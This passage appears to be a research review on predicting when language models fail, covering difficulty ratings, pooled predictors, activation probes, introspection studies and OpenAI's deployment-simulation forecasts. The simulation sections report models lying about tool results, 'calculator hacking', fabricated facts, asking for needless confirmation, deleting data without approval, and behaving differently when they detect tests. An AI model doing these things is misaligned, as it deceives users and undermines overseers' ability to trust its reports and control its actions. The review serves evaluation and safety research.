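On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did as well as the fine-tuned language model and gave more accurate probabilities. Training on the ratings took 4 seconds per model instead of 300 hours, not counting the work of rating the items. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings did worse than guessing, probably because they had learned which words went with the hard benchmarks in the training set, and those words didn't indicate difficulty in the same way elsewhere. Predictions from the demand ratings worsened much less, as one would expect if the ratings describe something real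 about the tasks.

Predictions were less accurate for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than the averages suggest. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, and for four small reasoning models from DeepSeek it was between 0.68 and 0.71 on the new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of items hard enough for the best models and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the training items cover. Harder items might fix this, but until someone shows that they do, about 0.7 is a more realistic expectation than 0.75 for current systems, since the leading models now reason in this way. The items were also cleaner than real work, because the researchers had removed those that looked ambiguous or wrongly marked and those on which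 two graders disagreed.

ADeLe supports only part of the view that failure depends mostly on the task. Its ratings describe the tasks, so they don't need redoing for a new model. But it trains each assessor on one model's outcomes, so the owner of a new model still has to run that model on rated items to train a new assessor.

Rating tasks on 18 demands instead of one difficulty also makes it possible to predict that two systems will fail on different tasks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, facing a task with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability is too low. A system with the second and third abilities swapped would probably pass, but might fail a task with demands 0, 1, 4 and 0, which the first system could do. Their measurements suggest that real models differ in this way. Scores for knowledge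 depended mostly on the size of the model, while scores for logical and quantitative reasoning were higher in models trained to reason at length, even fairly small ones. Replacing a large ordinary model with a small reasoning model could therefore change which tasks the system fails, as well as how many.

### One predictor for many models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one predictor on the pooled outcomes of eight language models instead of modelling the tasks. The models, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, wrote free-form answers to the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a judge model with access to the correct answers marked them. The predictor was another language model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to read a question, the name of the model that answered it, and the answer, and to predict whether the answer was right.

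For comparison, they trained eight separate predictors, one for each model, on about 10,000 examples each. The pooled predictor did better for all eight models, by an average of 2.22 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. For Gemma3-27B's answers, AUROC was 0.811 with the separate predictor and 0.865 with the pooled one. The total amount of training was the same in both cases, so the pooled predictor learned from eight times as many examples as each separate one. Pooling could help only if what the predictor learned from one model's mistakes also applied to the others.

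The improvement helps an owner who wants to show users only answers that are likely to be right. With errors limited to 5%, the pooled predictor let through 10.8% more of Llama3-70B's answers than a predictor trained on that model alone, and 30% more than filtering by the model's own confidence.

The most direct test of the view used two models whose outcomes were not in the pooled predictor's training data. On Phi-3-mini, the pooled predictor had an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own outcomes. On Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the pooled predictor had an AUROC of 0.877, against 0.876 for the one trained on the model's own outcomes. For these two models, training on the target model's own outcomes gave no advantage over training on outcomes from other models.

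This is less conclusive than it looks, because the predictor's input includes the answer. A predictor that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can mark "Sydney" as wrong whichever model wrote it. A good answer-checker would work on a new model even if no two models failed on the same question. Xiao and colleagues measured how much the answer contributes by training versions of the predictor on less information. When the predictor was given only the question, like an ordinary assessor, pooling improved accuracy by 2 percentage points. Pooling helped more when the predictor was also given the chosen option, but not the wording of the answer. Removing the model's name from this second version's input lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, still above the 0.810 of a predictor trained on a single model.

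The 2-point gain from using only the question is the best evidence here that models share failures, though it is small. Xiao and colleagues take it as a sign that models tend to get the same questions right. They also note that accuracy varied little between target models in 10 of the exam's subjects.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model is better than others at predicting its own failures, as it might be if failures came from each system's quirks. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own success and each other's. When the models were shown the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both models' success, probably because it had learned more of the correct answers. It scored 83.5% on MMLU, while Llama scored 78.3%. When the models were shown only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama was right about its own success 77.6% of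 the time, and Qwen reached 78.2%.

The comparison without answers is weak evidence. Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that always forecast success would be right equally often. Comparing two predictors that do no better than this provides little evidence about self-knowledge. The comparison with answers avoids this problem, but it mainly measures knowledge of the material. Together, the two comparisons make it unlikely that a model has a large advantage in predicting itself from the text alone, but a small advantage is still possible.

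The predictor transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new model. Xiao and colleagues tested the predictor trained on MMLU on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. It ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its probabilities were much less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating on 5% of the new dataset, or roughly 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031. The ranking may not hold up this well on a different kind of work, because the two datasets are fairly similar. Both mostly test knowledge and have short correct answers, and the predictor could again use its own knowledge to check them.

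### Predicting a model from its nearest relatives

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tests the idea that a new model fails where similar models fail. The study uses 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, covering maths, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. It keeps the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed, and sorts them into 25 groups, mainly by which models fail them. Some science questions are grouped with maths problems because the same models got them wrong.

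Saban then left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and predicted which groups of tasks the missing model would mostly fail. Copying the results of the most similar model gave an average AUROC of 0.88. Combining the five most similar models (the k-nearest-neighbour method) gave 0.84, and a majority vote of all the models gave 0.74.

The majority vote is the most direct test of the view, because it uses no information about which model it is predicting. It did clearly better than guessing, so the tasks alone explain a good part of the failures. But copying the results of a closely related model worked much better, so different kinds of model have different weaknesses. The results also varied widely between models. For Yi-34B, an older open model, the five-neighbour method scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing. For the six models that Saban ran directly, it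 scored between 0.95 and 1.00.

Saban attributes the difference to missing data. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the six benchmarks, and the study filled the gaps with each model's average. This is plausible, but the near-perfect scores are also doubtful. The four leading models are all labelled as failing the same 836 of the 1,253 tasks, and 809 of these come from two benchmarks, MMLU and a set of short programming exercises called MBPP. The shared failures include 71% of the sampled MMLU questions. The older Qwen2.5-72B answered 83.5% of MMLU correctly in Xiao and colleagues' tests, so a fault in the grading or the prompts is a more likely explanation than real failure. Such a fault would make all models tested in the same way appear to fail together, which would make it too easy to predict one model's failures from another's.

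The predictions are also too coarse for predicting failure on individual tasks. Each AUROC is based on only about 25 groups of tasks, and knowing that a model fails most tasks in a group doesn't identify which ones it will pass.

In a smaller experiment with 363 conversation tasks, five recent models shared some failures but not others. All five failed a group of 162 tasks, mostly from the longest conversations. DeepSeek-v3.2 passed every task in a group of 10, while the GPT and Claude models failed about nine in ten of them. Only GPT-5.4 failed another group of 21, and Saban suspects that a fault in the test software was the cause. The groups that separate the models are small, so these differences are worth investigating but not yet established. The large group strongly suggests that all five models handle something about long conversations badly.

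### New models and new kinds of task

The main objection to the view is that predictors carry over to new models better than to new kinds of task. Xiao and colleagues were surprised that their predictor needed no adjustment for two new models but needed recalibrating for a new set of questions. Ge and colleagues' predictor lost accuracy on new benchmarks even though the models and scaffolds were not new to it. ADeLe's assessors lost about 0.09 of AUROC on new benchmarks, although the model they were predicting had not changed. If predictors had learned how failure depends on the task, they should be able to identify hard tasks of an unfamiliar kind. They seem to learn something closer to which tasks are hard within the kinds they were trained on.

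Still, the view is about what happens when the system changes, and an owner who updates a coding agent usually keeps giving it bug reports from the same projects. That owner only needs a predictor that works on new models and familiar tasks. Poor transfer to new kinds of task is also compatible with failure depending on the task, because the features may just not capture difficulty well, as with GSO, where the problem statement gave little indication of it.

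The reply holds as long as the tasks stay the same, but people often give a better system harder or different tasks. Then the system and the tasks change together, but the main experiments in these studies change only one at a time. The owner has no good reason to expect smaller losses when both change.

The new models in these tests were also similar to the old ones. Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B both fall within the range of model sizes that Xiao and colleagues trained on. Ge and colleagues' method can't make predictions for a model it has no data on, because it can't estimate that model's ability. Saban cites earlier evidence that predictions based on similar models get worse when the new model is much stronger, and doesn't claim that groups built from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would work for a system as strong as GPT-5.

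When the tasks are of a familiar kind and a new system is close in strength to the old ones, a predictor trained on many systems can rank the new system's failures about as well as one trained on that system itself, at least if the predictor can read the answers. For predictions made before the run, there is still evidence that systems share failures, but it is weaker, and the new system's close relatives are a better guide than the average of all systems.

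## The view that failure depends on the particular system

If a system's close relatives predict its failures better than the average of all systems does, its own record should predict them better still. On the strongest version of this view, each system has its own gaps, and the best evidence of them is its own behaviour or its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). A failure predictor would therefore have to be fitted to each system.

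Suppose two models are asked which river runs through a small town. One model's training data included a page about the town and the other's didn't. The question is the same for both, so no description of the task can show which model will fail.

One model often succeeds where another fails. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In an average pair, one model was right and the other wrong on about 20% of factual questions and 25% of maths problems. A predictor that makes the same forecast for both models will be wrong about one of them whenever their results differ, so at least 10% of its forecasts on the factual questions will be wrong, however well it judges task difficulty. Some of the differences may be due to chance on a single run, which a predictor fitted to each model couldn't foresee either.

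### Weaknesses that the task doesn't explain

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) separates weaknesses that models share from those specific to one model. They wrote 100 school maths problems as templates in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing details such as names and numbers. The reasoning is the same in every language, so if a model solves a problem in English but not in Marathi, the maths isn't the cause of the failure.

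They then fitted a statistical model to the results of a range of open models. One term measures how hard each language is for all models. Another, the model-by-language term, measures how far a model's results in a language differ from what the model's general strength and the language's general difficulty would predict. Using known features, including the amount of web text in the language, its grammatical distance from English and the size of the model, the framework explains 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the model-by-language variation. It is therefore poor at identifying which model has unusual trouble with which language, though it is good at identifying languages that are hard for models in general.

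The unexplained gaps may be small, because the 23% is a share of a variance that may itself be small. When a language was left out of the fitting, the same framework predicted a model's accuracy in that language to within 6.0 percentage points, which leaves limited room for large gaps. Adding results on ten templates in the new language reduced the error to 4.19 points. Better features might explain more of the gaps, but a likely candidate, the mix of languages in each model's training data, describes the system rather than the task.

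### Fitting an assessor to the text of the questions

The simplest fitted predictor is an assessor trained on one model's outcome labels. For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues built twelve assessors for each of 41 language models, combining four ways of turning a question into numbers with three kinds of classifier. They score each model and assessor as a pair, partly because an owner can improve results with either a better assessor or a model whose failures are more regular. Their rules allow an assessor to use the model's activations on the question but not its answer, partly so that the model can't influence its assessor by writing persuasive answers.

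The baseline assessors used only the text of the question, and their AUROC on MMLU-Pro was mostly near chance. The best reached about 0.15 on a version of the Brier score where always predicting the model's average accuracy scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. None of the four ways of representing the text was consistently better than the others. For the most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, the accuracy-rejection curve varied substantially with the choice of assessor. On BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning problems, the pairs of models and assessors generally did worse, and different pairs did best.

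A predictor fitted to the right system is therefore still inadequate if its inputs don't reveal that system's gaps. Text-based assessors did much better on familiar tasks in the ADeLe experiments, probably because telling hard benchmarks from easy ones is easier than telling hard questions from easy ones within a single exam. The methods below add information from the target system itself.

### Asking the model about itself

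In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, without first writing an answer, their chance of answering a question correctly. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, the estimates were satisfactory on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use a model's statements about itself without taking them at face value. After the model has answered a question, they put about 50 follow-up questions to it, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" For each one they record the probability that the model replies "yes":

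z_j = P("yes" | question, answer, follow-up question j)

A linear predictor trained on outcome labels then learns how much weight to give each probability. Even if a model's output is always that it is right, its failures can still be predictable, as long as some of its "yes" probabilities shift when it is wrong. The method needs no access to activations. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the owner can estimate them by asking each question several times. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered AUROC by less than 0.02.

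For GPT-4o-mini, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.73 on school maths problems and 0.79 on programming contests, compared with 0.55 and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence alone. On two sets of open-ended questions, predictions based on the follow-up questions were often better than those of a linear predictor that used the model's activations.

Sam and colleagues also trained predictors on one size of Llama 3 and applied them to a larger one, without any outcome labels from the larger model. AUROC was 0.84 going from 3 to 8 billion parameters and 0.83 going from 8 to 70 billion. The single confidence score also did fairly well, at 0.79 and 0.78. These results only partly support the view that failure depends on the particular system, because the predictors used evidence from the larger model's own behaviour but their weights were learned from the smaller model. The test was also fairly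 easy, since both models belonged to the same family and answered questions from the same dataset.

### Probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property such as whether the answer will be correct. Researchers usually train one in four steps:

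1. They run the target model on a set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They save the hidden state of the last token at several layers. Ashuach and colleagues use the last token of the question, so the forecast is available before the model writes anything. In *LUMOS* (2026), the text also includes an answer, and the probe judges whether that answer is correct.
3. For each layer, they put the numbers on a common scale and fit a logistic regression.
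4. They choose the layer with the best AUROC on a separate set of questions, and test the probe on questions that played no part in the training or the choice. (Ashuach and colleagues mainly report an average over layers instead.)

The formula for the third step is

P(correct) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

In this formula, h is the hidden state, w holds a weight for each of its numbers, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to give high probabilities to answers marked right and low ones to answers marked wrong, usually with a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights 0.8 and 1.0 and a constant of 0.1. The sum would be 0.96 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.56, and the predicted chance of a correct answer would be 64%.

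The weights in w are meaningful only for the hidden states of the model they were trained on. Sam and colleagues couldn't apply their activation-based predictor to another size of Llama because the two models' activation vectors had different lengths. Even a new version of the same size might arrange its activations differently.

An ordinary probe uses one hidden state, but Gnosis, a predictor that Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, uses the final-layer hidden states of every token in the question and answer. It also uses the model's attention maps, which are grids showing how strongly each token draws on the others. Gnosis compresses both inputs to a fixed size, summarises them with small neural networks and outputs one probability. It has about 5 million parameters, and the target model's weights stay fixed. Scoring an answer takes about 25 milliseconds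 even when the answer is very long, while an 8-billion-parameter judge took up to 2.5 seconds.

The table gives AUROC for two Qwen3 models. The last two columns compare two predictors applied to the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, one trained on that model and the other on the smaller model.

| Questions | Simple probe, 1.7B model | Gnosis, 1.7B model | Gnosis trained on the 4B model | Gnosis trained on the 1.7B model, judging the 4B model |
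|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Gnosis clearly improves on the simple probe, but fitting it to the target model instead of the sibling adds only 0.01 to 0.03. Most of what it learns about failure therefore isn't specific to one model, at least within a family.

These scores also don't prove that the useful information is found only inside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the answer's text match or beat hidden-state probes in the usual setting, where the model has written the answer itself. The main Gnosis comparison doesn't include such a baseline, so features of the text may account for some of its success.

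The same study did find information that the model's output does not express. In one task, an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is right, which cannot be determined from the position alone. On short paths, a probe separated right from wrong positions with a score of 0.70, against 0.59 for the model's own output (0.5 is chance). On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54, and the study found essentially no concealed knowledge.

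### Whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself

The case for fitting is strongest if a model's internal states contain information about its behaviour that no outsider could learn from the questions and the model's past answers. Researchers call this privileged access, and they disagree about whether language models have it.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found evidence that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can. They fine-tuned models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves, such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4%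 on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Because the advantage appeared in both directions, it can't come from one model being better at prediction. More data didn't remove it either, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although it had received no new training in self-prediction. Self-predictions can therefore partly follow a change in the model, while a fixed record of old outcomes cannot.

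These experiments tested much simpler behaviour than success or failure at a task. When predicting features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Correctness is harder to predict because it depends on the facts as well as the output. To predict that it will get the capital of Australia wrong, a model must both predict that it will answer "Sydney" and identify that answer as incorrect.

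A model may predict itself well only because it resembles itself, in which case a very similar model would predict it equally well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this with 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They measured each model's preference between two sentences both from the probabilities it assigned to them and from its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than this pattern would suggest. The comparison included models that differed only in their random starting weights.

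Unlike the earlier design, this one can separate self-knowledge from similarity. But the models were not trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had found that models did this poorly without training, so the two results are compatible.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that models without special training generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of a future response and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning about it. This is some evidence that the advantage doesn't require special training. However, the comparison was with an average of other models, not with nearly identical models, so similarity could still explain the result.

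In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce, and the model must represent something about those states instead of merely using them. They re-examined experiments in which a model has to predict labels that researchers derived from its own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the model, so success on those tasks doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its states. They accept that the self-prediction advantage in *Looking Inward* meets the first condition, but not that it meets the second, because the model might be simulating its own response. Only the first condition matters for predicting failures, because an owner doesn't need to know whether a forecast comes from introspection or simulation,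 as long as outsiders can't match it.

Information can also be present in a model before it shows up in the model's answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence they had altered. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights, so success on this task needn't indicate any general self-knowledge. An artificial disturbance is also very different from an ordinary wrong answer. Still, the gap early in training is a reason not to judge what a probe could find by the model's answers.

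Ashuach and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own correctness. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations on the question or another model's. Over the full test sets, Gemma-2-9B was the only model whose own activations had an advantage on factual questions, and the advantage was small. No model's own activations had an advantage in maths. Xiao and colleagues had also found no clear self-prediction advantage when models saw only the text of the question.

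The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding the effect. If two models usually succeed on the same questions, signs that one is about to succeed also predict success for the other. So they repeated the comparison on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, every target model's own activations now gave better predictions, closing about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. This advantage grew in the deeper layers, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model has recalled a particular fact. In maths, a model's own activations still gave no advantage.

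This is good evidence that models carry some private information about factual answers, but it overstates how useful that information is. The other model's probe is at a disadvantage on the selected questions, because any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong conclusion about the target. An owner also can't identify these questions without running and grading both models. Across all questions, another model's activations usually predicted the target's success about as well as the target's own did.

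### New kinds of question

Like the ADeLe assessors, a probe can do worse on new kinds of question even when its system hasn't changed. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) trained a probe on the last-layer hidden states of Llama-3-8B, with outcome labels from TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA but fell to 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52) on SelfAware, a set of questions with no known answer, so it was no better than guessing there.

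This is partly because "correct" means different things in the two sets. A correct TriviaQA response contains the right answer, while a correct SelfAware response contains a phrase such as "I don't know". Signs that a model has recalled a fact needn't show that it will admit ignorance. The model gave only 36 correct responses to the 500 SelfAware questions, which makes the estimates imprecise. Of the probes on four layers, only the one on layer 8, which scored 0.63 on SelfAware, was still above chance after a correction for multiple tests.

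Methods based on the model's output failed on these questions too. One of them scores each answer by the probability that the model assigns to its being true. For GPT-4o, the method's AUROC fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331 on SelfAware, which means that the model tended to score its made-up answers higher than its admissions that it didn't know.

A change in what counts as "correct" can't explain every such failure. Sam and colleagues trained predictors for Llama 3 70B on SQuAD, a question-answering set, and tested them on Natural Questions, where success also means giving the right answer. The predictor based on activations scored 0.49, and the one based on follow-up questions scored 0.90. When trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD, they scored 0.50 and 0.79. The follow-up predictor has only about 50 inputs, compared with thousands for the activation predictor, so it has less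 room to learn patterns that hold in only one dataset. An owner who gives the same system a new kind of question should therefore collect some outcome labels for those questions before relying on the old predictor.

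## The view that a changed system must be measured afresh

The most cautious view applies this advice to new versions of the system as well as new kinds of question. Outcome labels from the old version can't show which weaknesses the developers have removed or introduced, so the owner should test the changed system on inputs like those it will face in use before relying on any forecast about it.

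The best argument for the view is that a new version can fail in ways that no earlier version did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure, called calculator hacking, which appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model did arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a web search. A predictor trained on the records of earlier models would have had no examples of this to learn from. Running the new version can reveal such a failure even if nobody has a theory of what causes it, as long as somebody examines the outputs.

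ADeLe and the method from Ge and colleagues rely on describing the task, but even they need some results from the new model. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many new runs an owner needs, and on which inputs.

### Simulating a release

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, replay old conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

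1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
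4. For each kind of misbehaviour, including any that the audit finds, they fix the instructions for a grader model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast, and they freeze it.
5. After release, the same grader marks real conversations with the new model, and they compare the observed rate with the forecast.

If the grader flags 50 of 200,000 regenerated replies for some behaviour, the forecast is a failure rate of 25 per 100,000. This rate applies across many inputs and doesn't predict what will happen in any one conversation.

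The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. The sample excludes business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

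Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the outcomes were already available.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The easiest test is whether the simulation predicts if a rate will rise or fall from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Over all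 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

The scores of 92% and 54% overstate the gap between the two methods. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties on extremist content, where neither the old model nor the new one failed any prompt, so the test gave no direction. Without those three cases, the other method scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10. For changes of every size, the scores are 20 out of 27 and 16 out of 27, respectively.

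The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale across three releases, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even a rough idea of which are common and which are rare would be enough to produce a high correlation.

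A harder test is to beat the assumption that nothing changes, so that each behaviour keeps the rate it had in the last version. The simulation failed this test for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count of K incidents in N replies:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation's average loss (lower is better) over the 20 categories was no lower than that of the no-change assumption (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

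| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old rate. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of about 21, predicting 1.7 per 100,000 when the true figure was 35.2, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

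The loss gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few categories decide the result, and the test could easily have missed a real advantage. The simulation's better result on lying about tools and its worse result on fabricated facts almost cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. The count of categories is slightly more favourable to the simulation, which had the lower loss in 11 of 20. It had the lower loss in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. This makes sense because a prediction of "no change" is hard to beat when little changes, but an owner doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change little.

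### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one (environment mismatch) or because people have different conversations with the new model (prefix mismatch). To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on prefixes from its own conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / observed rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes / simulated rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes / observed rate)

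GPT-5.4 writes the replies in every term. The first factor changes only the prefixes, so it measures prefix mismatch. The second factor keeps the real deployment's prefixes and changes only the environment. If the first were 2 and the second 0.5, they would cancel, and the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

Environment mismatch caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. The lesson for other owners is to test the whole target system rather than the new model by itself.

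Prefix mismatch was smaller, but these releases were modest changes. Users might bring a much more capable model, or one with a new tool, requests that the old conversations don't contain. Rates can also drift when the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best source of prefixes.

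Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with less representative data from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. An outside auditor without access to OpenAI's records could therefore make rough forecasts.

Real conversations have another advantage over artificial tests, because models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional evaluations.

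### Later releases and coding agents

OpenAI now reports simulations when it releases models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two simulations to reduce the effect of environment mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 reply to the same conversation prefixes from GPT-5.5, and the forecast is the relative change in the rate of unwanted behaviour between them. If the artificial environment doubled both rates, the relative change would stay the same. Before release, OpenAI also checked the environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, for which the company knew the true rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

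However, the fifth step of the method failed when the model changed. OpenAI had altered its simulation so much since releasing GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. To learn how far to trust such forecasts, a system's owner has to keep using the old measuring procedure long enough to check them.

Coding agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services. They showed a judge model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the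 simulator had all these aids, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without the aids, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of its real internal use showed increases of similar size. The simulated result was only partly a forecast from old data, because some of the prefixes came from a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than GPT-5.6 Sol.

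All these forecasts concern misbehaviour, but the procedure would also work for ordinary mistakes if a grader could recognise them. That is hard in past conversations, which don't come with an answer key.

### Testing a new model on a small reference set

Few owners have hundreds of thousands of conversations to replay, and many need predictions for individual inputs. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, proposed a cheaper approach that combines a small fresh measurement with old records:

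1. Collect the results of many earlier models on a large set of questions, and choose about 100 of the questions as a reference set.
2. Train one general assessor on all the earlier models. Its inputs are a numerical description of a question and the model's passes and failures on the reference set.
3. Run the new model on the reference set only, and give its results to the assessor along with each new question.

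The assessor uses the reference results to characterize the new model. If the model fails the reference questions on arithmetic, the assessor can lower its estimates of success on similar questions, as it learned to do from earlier models with the same pattern of results.

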